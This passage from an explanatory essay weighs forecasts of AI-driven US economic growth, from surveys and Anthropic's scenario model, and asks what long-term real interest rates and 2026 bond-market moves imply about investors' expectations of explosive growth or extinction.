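Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants first forecast growth without assuming a particular rate of AI progress, then forecast it assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030.

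In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory in the world. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so participants had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it. The table shows the median forecasts of average yearly US growth, with the two AI groups combined.

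| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent respectively, or 2.5 percent when weighted by those probabilities. That is about half a percentage point above most government and private forecasts. Even under rapid progress, no group's median forecast was close to 30 percent.

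The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth if many people left the workforce or society became unstable.

Karger and colleagues then broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent reflects each person's own uncertainty, 16 percent reflects disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth, and only 0.3 percent reflects disagreement about how fast AI will progress. These economists therefore disagreed more about economics than about AI, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI and much less about economics. A separate panel in February 2026 also suggests this,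 since its members thought rapid progress more likely but gave similar growth forecasts. However, some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be about what "rapid" means, because two people who accept the rapid scenario may imagine quite different machines.

The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of invited experts completed it. Participants saw charts of past growth next to the questions, which may have pulled their answers towards past rates.

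The survey's biggest limitation for judging explosive growth is that participants gave only a middle estimate and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Someone who saw a 5 percent chance of 30 percent growth could give the same three numbers as someone who considered it impossible. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent when they combined the answers, although some AI experts had forecast well above that. The survey is good evidence that most economists don't expect explosive growth, but it can't show how small a chance they give it.

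### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues started from the other end. They did not ask anyone for a growth rate, but chose values for what AI can do and how much people use it, and calculated the growth that would follow. Three numbers matter most: the share of all work that AI can affect ($m$), how often people use it for that work ($d$), and the productivity gain when they do ($a$, on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying them by labour's 60 percent share of income gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity:

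$$\text{rise in productivity} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

In the extreme scenario this is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.144$, or about 14 percent, close to the model's exact figure of 13.4 percent.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
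| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes investment more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than it would without AI. The size of that increase depends on how readily savers and foreign investors supply the money. If they respond much less than Korinek and colleagues assume, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21 percent instead of 32 percent. If they supply any amount at an unchanged return, it rises by 43 percent.

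In the extreme scenario, the owners of capital receive nearly the whole increase in GDP. Knowledge workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, and 18 percent of them are unemployed. Other workers earn a third more because their labour has become scarce. These gains and losses roughly cancel out, so the total income of workers barely changes.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that today's data cannot rule out any of them. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The share of all work done with AI, now about 1.4 percent, is one figure to watch. By the start of 2030, it would reach 4 percent if it doubled about every 28 months, or 30 percent if it doubled every nine or ten months.

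They also asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, and put the answers into the model. The typical result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, adds that about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. Averaged over 2025 to 2029, the typical answers imply growth of roughly 3.7 percent a year, well above the 2.4 percent that the public predicted in Karger and colleagues' survey. The two surveys questioned different people at different times. But people asked for a growth rate probably start from past growth, while people asked about AI's progress don't work out its effect on GDP. The model may also overestimate the growth that their answers imply.

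### Why research adds so little in the model

Korinek co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues in which automated research can lead to a singularity within six years. Even in the Anthropic model's extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030.

The difference comes from how AI affects research. In the Anthropic model, the share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, starting at 3.5 percent in 2024. AI increases research only by making the economy larger, so a third more GDP pays for about a third more research. That raises the yearly growth in ideas from 1.67 percent to about 2 percent. Ideas also get harder to find, and the extra ideas take decades to accumulate. If research stayed at its higher level forever, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than without AI.

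The model also leaves out the feedback loop, since new ideas make people more productive but don't improve AI or automate more work. Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress in advance, so any gains from AI improving itself are already in the assumed values of $m$ and $a$. This makes sense for a model that stops in 2030 and compares different speeds of progress. But the model could not produce an intelligence explosion, so the small research effect is no evidence against one. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the effect "likely a lower bound", and several economists who reviewed the work told Anthropic that it might understate how much AI could speed up technology.

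The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would raise growth, and recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and the fall in demand when people lose their jobs, which would lower it. It ignores the direct boost to GDP from building data centres, so a strong quarter such as the third of 2026 is not a sign that the economy is on the substantial path. Anthropic reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

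### Which assumptions produce the gap?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the best-known low estimates. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* predicts that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He thinks most of the tasks that current AI can affect are low in value, cannot yet be reliably automated, or both.

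Acemoglu's method is much like the multiplication above, so the estimates are easy to compare. He estimates a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, the same gain that the modest scenario reaches by 2030. The gain in the extreme scenario is about 20 times as large because it multiplies three higher assumptions. AI can affect 2.5 times as much work as in the modest scenario, people use it three times as often, and it helps 2.7 times as much when they do. Someone who accepted the extreme scenario's assumption about how much work AI can affect, but kept the modest values for use and for gains per task, would expect a productivity gain of less than 2 percent.

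The same arithmetic helps to explain why economists expect so little growth from very capable AI. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours by 2030, not far below the 30 percent of work in Anthropic's extreme scenario. But they expect total factor productivity to grow by only 2 percent a year. That is one point above its recent rate, and the extra point adds up to about 5 percent over five years. For both forecasts to be right, AI would have to raise productivity by roughly 40 percent on the work it is used for, about what trials find today. This comparison is rough, because hours in which someone uses AI are not the same as tasks that AI does, but it suggests that the economists expect AI to spread widely and to assist workers more than it replaces them. That is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which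 AI surpasses people at most tasks at no greater cost, unless firms take a long time to reorganise around it.

Raising growth from 15 percent to a lasting 30 percent would require machines to do most physical work as well as knowledge work, or AI research to speed itself up. None of these forecasts assumes either. Korinek and colleagues exclude both, and their 15 percent comes from AI spreading quickly through knowledge work, which is about 62 percent of employment. That source of growth weakens once AI has spread through most knowledge work.

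In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of US income per person since 1870 with several possible continuations. Most stay close to the old trend, but in a "benign singularity" income rises almost vertically, and in an "extinction singularity" it falls to zero. Both of these lines are hypothetical, and the bank saw little evidence for giving either much weight. The other forecasts include neither outcome. Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's scenarios assume that society survives, and a small chance of extinction would barely change a median growth forecast of 2.5 percent.

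## What would expected explosive growth do to interest rates?

Median forecasts don't reflect small chances of explosive growth or extinction, but interest rates must reflect them to some extent, because anyone who lends money for 30 years is exposed to whatever happens in that time. In the standard theory, people who expect to be much richer or dead have little reason to lend, so either belief raises real interest rates. The size of the increase depends on how likely people think the outcome is, and a modest probability has a surprisingly small effect.

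### A saver's choice

Suppose someone can spend one more dollar today or lend it for a year at the real interest rate $r$. With continuous compounding, the loan returns $e^{r}$ dollars. An extra dollar is worth less to people who consume more, and economists usually assume that its value is proportional to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is consumption and $\gamma$ is risk aversion. Doubling someone's consumption then cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if $\gamma$ is 1 and to a quarter if $\gamma$ is 2.

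The saver also discounts next year out of impatience, at a rate $\rho$, and because of a yearly chance $m$ that humanity will not survive. They are content with their plan when the last dollar is worth as much spent as lent:

$$C_0^{-\gamma} = e^{r}\,e^{-\rho-m}\,E\!\left[C_1^{-\gamma}\right]$$

If the left side is larger, the saver spends more and lends less. When everyone wants to do that, borrowers have to raise the rate they offer until the two sides are equal again.

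Let $x = \ln(C_1/C_0)$ be the growth of consumption, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $e^{-\gamma x}$ is then $e^{-\gamma\mu + \frac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2}$. Dividing both sides by $C_0^{-\gamma}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$r = \rho + m + \gamma\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

- **Impatience ($\rho$)** is often set at about 1 percent a year.
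- **Extinction risk ($m$)** raises the rate one for one. A 2 percent chance of extinction each year adds about 2 percentage points, because nobody will be there to enjoy the repayment.
- **Expected growth ($\gamma\mu$)** raises the rate because people who will be rich later would rather spend now.
- **Precaution ($-\frac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$)** lowers it. People who are unsure about the future save in case it goes badly, since a dollar is worth most to them when they are poor.

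Precaution has little effect on interest rates in normal times. If consumption growth varies by 2 percentage points from year to year and $\gamma$ is 2, precaution lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. It matters much more when people are unsure what growth will average over many years. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive a version of the equation for long-term bonds in which this uncertainty has a larger effect the longer the bond's term. If people are uncertain by 2 points about average growth over the next 30 years, and $\gamma$ is still 2, precaution lowers the 30-year rate by 2.4 points.

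Precautionary saving can offset most of the effect of faster growth on interest rates. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an AI boom that raises average growth from 2 to 7 percent. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the safe interest rate in that model rises by only half a percentage point, because people save heavily in case the boom doesn't come.

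Uncertainty about AI can lower interest rates only if AI also makes bad outcomes worse or more likely, for instance by threatening people's wages. If AI might make people richer and could not make anyone poorer, rates would have to rise. A dollar repaid later would be worth less to lenders, because they might be richer by then.

### One point of interest for each point of growth

In a January 2023 essay, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this theory to AI. They reasoned that advanced AI would either speed up growth enormously or threaten human survival, and that the prospect of either would raise long-term real interest rates. But those rates were low, with the 30-year US rate at 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. So either markets did not expect such AI within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong. The essay treats market prices as decisive evidence against such AI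 arriving within ten years.

Chow and his co-authors set $\gamma$ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent in their baseline, which gives the rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a percentage point to the real interest rate. If people were certain that growth would rise from 2 to 30 percent, the real rate would rise from 3 to 31 percent. The real rate had never been above 5 percent in the inflation-linked bond data they used.

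The rule depends on $\gamma$, and economists disagree about its value. The usual estimates of how readily people shift spending over time imply values between 0.5 and 5. The table shows the real rate when growth is certain, impatience is 1 percent and nobody fears extinction.

| Growth per year | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
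| 10% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 30% | 15% | 31% | 71% |

Even in the left-hand column, real rates would be far outside modern experience if explosive growth were certain. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin called the argument a "simple gut check" that rules out 30 percent growth soon, but said 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. By the rule of thumb, 5 percent growth would add only 2 or 3 percentage points, and long-term rates had already risen by about that much since the pandemic, probably because of inflation and monetary policy.

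Borrowers, like savers, would push rates up. Halperin pointed out that technology companies are issuing very large bonds to pay for data centres, which leaves less money for everyone else to borrow. In the $Y = AK$ economy described earlier, 30 percent growth required machines that produce $1.40 a year for each dollar they cost. After subtracting wear, such a machine would earn its owner 135 percent a year, and nobody who could buy one would lend at 3 percent.

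### Do real rates follow growth in practice?

The theory is about long-term rates. Over a year or two, interest rates often affect growth instead, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy. Inflation also makes the relationship harder to measure, because most bonds pay a fixed number of dollars and researchers have to guess what inflation lenders expected. According to Andrews and Farboodi, earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates.

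In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) measured real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, so they didn't have to estimate expected inflation. They also built a larger sample by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary ten-year bond yields. They adjusted both samples for the risk of government default, and compared the real rates with forecasts of growth over the next ten years from surveys covering 89 countries.

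The table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate was for each extra point of expected growth. Where the table gives a range, one figure comes from forecasts of GDP and the other from forecasts of consumption.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
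| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

The comparison of levels uses about 400 observations for inflation-linked bonds and between 1,700 and 2,000 for ordinary bonds. Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are significant at the 5 percent level. Chow and colleagues prefer the comparisons of changes, whose coefficients average 0.53. That corresponds to the left-hand column of the earlier table, where 30 percent growth gives a real rate of 15 percent.

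Expected growth explains only a small part of why rates differ. It accounts for 21 to 27 percent of the variation in the levels of inflation-linked yields, and for at most 10 percent in every other comparison. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues also left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. An AI-driven jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would be 56 times as large as the biggest change they kept, so the result supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

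They also compared real rates with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, using bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher rates came before faster growth. On the best-fit line for the ten-year data, a real rate of 1.6 percent goes with later growth of 2.6 percent, and a rate of −0.2 percent with growth of 0.7 percent. That is close to one for one, but the evidence is thinner than the charts make it look. The American data start in 1999, so by 2022 only four year-ends had 20 years of later growth to measure, and those four periods mostly overlap.

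Chow and colleagues have revised the paper several times. The 2023 essay claims that rates would rise under "every mainstream economic model". The November 2023 draft lists exceptions, and its section on cause and effect, which was to use patent announcements, was unfinished. In the December 2024 abstract, reposted in climateerinvest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), they wrote that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi's more cautious summary, the June 2026 version reports that real rates correlate positively with expected and actual growth, and shows that uncertainty about AI could lower rates.

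### How far can a small probability move a bond?

So far we have assumed that everyone is certain of the boom. Now suppose investors see a 20 percent chance of explosive growth over the next 30 years and an 80 percent chance of ordinary growth at 2 percent. Expected growth rises by 5.6 points, to 7.6 percent, but the real rate should rise by less than that, because a bond's price is an average of what its payment is worth in each future, and that worth can't fall below zero.

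At a real rate of 2 percent, a promise of $100 in 30 years costs about $55. If there is a 20 percent chance that the money will be almost worthless to its owner, buyers will pay 80 percent of that, or $44. A price of $44 means a yield of 2.7 percent. In general, if the payment becomes worthless with probability $q$ and the other futures stay as they were, the price falls by the factor $1-q$, and the yield on a 30-year bond rises by

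$$\Delta r = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{30}$$

This is the most that a probability $q$ can add to the yield, however extreme the outcome is. A probability of 20 percent can add at most 0.7 percentage points, and 50 percent at most 2.3 points. The formula follows from Andrews and Farboodi's bond equation, which treats both extinction and limitless wealth as a date after which owning assets no longer matters to anyone. A 20 percent chance over 30 years is the same as a yearly risk of 0.74 percent, so this limit is the $m$ term again.

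The next table shows how much the 30-year yield would rise if faster growth began today and lasted for the life of the bond, with $\gamma$ at 1.

| Chance of the boom | Growth of 5% | Growth of 10% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 7.3 | 15 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 7.6 | 24 |

(These rates are continuously compounded, which is why certainty adds 24 points here and 28 in the rule of thumb.)

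A 1 percent chance that life goes on as normal keeps the yield 9 points lower than it would be without that chance. The bond is worth far more to its owner in that future than in the others, so that future largely determines the price. Low yields are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but only weak evidence that they consider it impossible. A 26 percent chance of a boom or of extinction could by itself explain a one-point rise in the 30-year real rate.

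Yields are also a poor guide to the size of a boom that investors think unlikely. If investors see a 20 percent chance of a boom, the yield differs by only a third of a percentage point depending on whether they expect the boom to bring growth of 5 percent or 30 percent.

Comparing bonds of different maturities helps a little. If the entire 20 percent chance falls between the tenth and twentieth years from now, the ten-year yield doesn't change, but the market-implied rate for lending during that second decade rises by 2.2 percentage points, three times as much as the 30-year yield does.

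### What if growth comes as new goods?

Expected growth in consumption makes saving less attractive at a given interest rate only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who will have ten times as much of what they buy today would get little from an extra dollar. But if AI leads to drugs that add decades of healthy life, people might want to save as much as they can to buy them.

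Chow and colleagues accept the point, which they credit to Trammell's work on new products. A simple case shows how it changes the equation. Suppose people spread their spending evenly over all the products that exist, and the value of an extra dollar depends on how much they already spend on each one. If the number of products grows at a rate $n$, the growth term becomes

$$\gamma(\mu - n)$$

When new products appear as fast as spending grows, $n$ equals $\mu$ and growth has no effect on the interest rate. When they appear half as fast, growth has half the effect it would have with no new products.

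For new products to keep interest rates from rising at all before a boom that investors were certain of, the range of products would have to expand as fast as the economy. At 30 percent growth, it would have to double every 2.6 years, and the new products would have to be as desirable as the old ones. Robots that build more houses and grow more food wouldn't count. New products therefore probably weaken the link between expected growth and interest rates without eliminating it, although nobody has measured by how much. The objection also doesn't apply to the effect of extinction risk on interest rates, because people wouldn't be alive to use the new products.

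Chow and colleagues discuss a similar exception, in which people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's. Growth that makes everyone richer together would then not change how much they value an extra dollar. People who also care about their absolute living standards would still save less.

### Would people save more to own the machines?

Someone who expects AI to take their job might save as much as possible now to own part of the capital that replaces them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this competition to own capital and finds that interest rates go up, even though more saving normally lowers them.

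In the model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. Households then divide up the AI workers, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how much each household's share depends on the capital it owns on that day. At $\lambda = 0$ every household gets the same share, which makes the model equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. At $\lambda = 1$ a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour.

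The model's results also depend on when households expect AI to arrive. Maresca uses one set of forecasts from Ajeya Cotra, who was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and another from the forecasting website Metaculus, which puts a higher probability on arrival in the next few years. The table shows real interest rates in the first year, before any such AI exists. If households did not expect AI at all, rates would be about 3 percent.

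| Importance of wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| $\lambda = 4$ | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise even though households save far more, because households are competing for claims on future AI workers and only capital provides them. They buy so much capital that its ordinary return falls, but each unit also carries one of these claims. Bonds don't, so households will hold them only if they pay a high interest rate. Because all households start out equal and save equally, they end up with the same shares as before and have given up consumption without gaining an advantage.

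Households in the model save about 80 percent of output at the start, which Maresca calls extreme. He expects borrowing limits and differences in people's beliefs to moderate the response in reality. The assumption that bonds don't count in the race for AI capital matters even more. If owners of government bonds could exchange them for AI capital just before the machines arrived, bonds would be nearly as useful in that race, and much of the extra interest would disappear. The model also fixes the number of AI workers forever, whereas the case for explosive growth depends on firms building more of them. The $\lambda = 0$ row doesn't depend on any of this, and its 30-year rates are still roughly 3 to 4 points above normal.

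### What if bondholders don't share in the growth?

The $\mu$ in the equation is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. Suppose the owners of AI companies expect their consumption to grow by 30 percent a year, while everyone else expects theirs to fall by 1 percent a year. With $\gamma$ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent, the owners would lend only at an interest rate of 31 percent or more, while everyone else would lend at zero.

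Chow and colleagues gave two replies in the 2023 essay. First, asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on interest rates. Second, the whole economy could not grow by 30 percent without benefiting nearly everyone.

The first reply works if the owners can borrow against their future wealth, because they would then borrow from everyone else to spend now and push up the interest rate. But banks may not accept profits from a future boom as collateral. If the owners can't borrow, the people most eager to save end up holding the bonds and setting their price. The second reply may hold for growth of 30 percent, but slower booms can leave many people without a share of the gains. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 and the total income of workers barely changes.

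Maresca later based a model on this difference between households and reached the opposite of his 2025 result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares, rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds gain little and may lose their wages.

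This is the most serious objection to reading growth forecasts from bond yields, because it could mean that expected growth lowers yields instead of just raising them less. It applies only if a large group of savers expects to miss out on the boom, can't easily buy shares in it and still has enough money to influence the bond market. Workers without savings have little effect on yields, however much they fear automation, because they buy few bonds.

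### Would people who expect to die spend their savings?

The extinction term assumes that people save less when they think the world may end. They have some reason to, because they can enjoy what they spend now even if the world ends later. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, for example, has at most a 50 percent chance of using money saved for a retirement ten years away, which is a reason to spend some of it on a holiday now. People may not actually behave this way. They might plan only for the futures in which they survive, since their savings make no difference in the others, but they would then be ignoring what they could enjoy before an extinction.

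No data exist on interest rates under a real threat of extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on evidence about how people behave when they expect to live longer or shorter lives. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people in the areas that received it first saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

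These studies support the mechanism, but they are only indirect evidence about the bond market. Most measure education or farm investment, and a person who dies early can leave money to children, which isn't possible after extinction. Studies of the fear of nuclear war are more relevant, but Chow and colleagues consider them severely limited. Most people also expected some of the population to survive a nuclear war. A disaster that leaves people alive but poor makes safe savings more valuable, so fear of one should lower real rates.

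Even if people respond as the theory assumes, a few of them can't move the market. The forum post *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that an investor who expects transformative AI soon can't benefit from betting on higher rates, because the winnings would arrive when the investor was either dead or too rich to care. The investor can only consume more, and one person's consumption is too small to affect interest rates. Rates therefore rise only if savers with a large share of the world's wealth expect the boom or the catastrophe and change their spending because of it.

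## What have bond markets done as AI has advanced?

Long-term real interest rates in the United States have risen by about 1.5 percentage points since the beginning of 2023. The theory predicts a rise if AI has led investors to expect faster growth or to see a greater risk of extinction. But these rates have fallen, on average, in the weeks around the release of major AI models.

### Real yields since 2021

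Most of the TIPS yields below are monthly averages from two series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database: *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The latest 30-year figure is a daily yield from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

| | 10-year TIPS | 30-year TIPS |
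|---|---|---|
| Lowest month of 2021 | −1.07% (August) | −0.44% (November) |
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 1.60% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| Latest | 2.78% (October 2026) | 2.96% (4 August 2026) |

The 30-year yield was probably higher by the autumn, since the 10-year yield rose by almost 0.4 points between early August and October.

The 10-year real yield was higher in October than in any month from 2003 to 2024 except November 2008, when it averaged 2.89 percent. Investors were panicking in November 2008 and sold whatever was hard to trade, including TIPS, so a high real yield doesn't always mean that investors expect a boom.

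About two thirds of the rise in the 10-year yield since 2021 came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Central banks were raising interest rates quickly that year to bring down inflation. AI is a more plausible cause of the remaining 1.3 points, but the timing fits poorly. The yield had already reached 2.41 percent by October 2023. AI then improved enormously, yet the yield was lower in June 2026, at 2.18 percent, before rising by 0.6 points over the next four months.

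The pattern across maturities fits an AI explanation somewhat better. Together, the 10-year and 30-year yields imply a rate for lending that starts in ten years and ends in thirty. That rate rose from roughly 1.5 percent in January 2023 to 3.2 percent in early August 2026, while the 10-year yield rose by only 1.1 points. Central banks mainly influence rates over the next few years, so they are unlikely to explain most of the rise in a rate for lending that far ahead. Expectations of a boom in the 2040s or worries about government debt could explain it.

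If AI caused the entire rise of 1.5 percentage points in the 30-year yield since January 2023, the formula for small probabilities implies that the chance investors assign to a boom or extinction within 30 years rose from zero to at least 37 percent. If AI caused a quarter of the rise, the formula implies at least 11 percent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the rise had other causes.

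### Why did real yields jump in 2026?

By August, real yields across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, according to Robertson's Reuters analysis, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Expected inflation had changed little. In September, the economist Menzie Chinn compared Treasury and TIPS yields in *Is It Real?* (2026) and found that most of the rise in 10-year rates since February was in real rates. Investors and analysts have offered four main explanations for the rise.

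**Higher productivity.** Jacob Manoukian, an investment strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested that bond investors might be anticipating the gains from AI investment (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). But he spoke only of "a little bit of a better productivity cycle". By the usual rule of thumb, an extra 0.6 percentage points of expected growth would account for the whole rise in yields between June and October. Another investor in Robertson's article described US growth of 1.5 to 2 percent as solid, and neither was talking about growth anywhere near 30 percent.

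**Borrowing by AI companies.** Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. At that pace they would borrow about $350 billion over the year, nearly a fifth of the US government's expected deficit of $1.9 trillion. This explanation overlaps with the first, because the companies are borrowing in the hope that AI will be profitable. But even bond buyers who doubt that it will be may demand higher interest rates because so many bonds are for sale.

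**Government deficits.** The US deficit is about 6 percent of GDP, France's 5 percent and Britain's 4 percent. Lenders may want a higher return to hold so much public debt, especially if they fear that governments will struggle to repay it. The economist Robin Brooks favours this explanation in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026). He points out that companies are still borrowing far less, relative to their saving, than they did in the dot-com boom, while government borrowing is large by historical standards. But the US deficit was about as large in 2023 and 2024, so deficits explain a sudden rise in yields in 2026 only if lenders became more worried about them.

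**Monetary policy.** Investors expected central banks to raise interest rates, and central banks had stopped the bond buying that used to hold yields down. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* connects the rise in yields to fears that inflation would force the Federal Reserve to act. On 24 September the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2004, after a strong early report on the economy (Phillips 2026, *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*).

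All four could be partly right, and they can reinforce one another. For instance, if data-centre construction heats up the economy, the Federal Reserve may have to raise rates.

### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in early November, as investors worried about tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. Brooks treated that week as a natural experiment, reasoning that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen along with the shares.

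The first of Brooks's two comparisons used the monthly jobs report, which showed 165,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000. Good news about jobs usually raises the two-year Treasury yield, because it makes higher interest rates more likely. If growth depended heavily on AI, he reasoned, the yield should have risen less than usual in a week when investors had lost confidence in AI. It rose by 0.05 percentage points, no less than usual.

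The second comparison was between maturities. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the implied rate for a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not. Brooks concluded that deficits, not AI, had pushed up long-term yields.

One week of trading can't settle whether AI has raised yields. If AI had added half a percentage point to yields and the sell-off removed a fifth of that, yields would fall by 0.1 points. The 10-year Treasury yield moved by more than that between 29 July and 4 August, when it ranged from 4.63 to 4.75 percent. The election may also have changed what investors expected from the government's budget. And the fall in 10-year yields is what we would expect if investors thought AI would raise growth mostly within the next decade. Brooks's test is some evidence against a large AI effect on very distant rates. It is weaker evidence that deficits pushed yields up, because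 he infers this by ruling out AI, and there are other possible causes.

Data from the rest of November add a little support. *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes a continuing fall in AI shares. By 30 November, inflation-linked government bonds worldwide had lost 1.91 percent in the month and ordinary government bonds 0.43 percent, the widest monthly gap since December 2022. Bond yields rise when prices fall, so real yields seem to have risen while AI shares were falling. But oil prices also fell, which reduced demand for protection against inflation, and investors expected tighter monetary policy in the United States and Britain.

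### What happened around 30 model releases

A more systematic approach is to look at many pieces of AI news and check whether yields moved in the same direction each time. Andrews and Farboodi did this in July 2026 with the main models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between November 2022 and December 2025. They covered 31 models released on 30 dates, because Claude 1 and GPT-4 came out on the same day.

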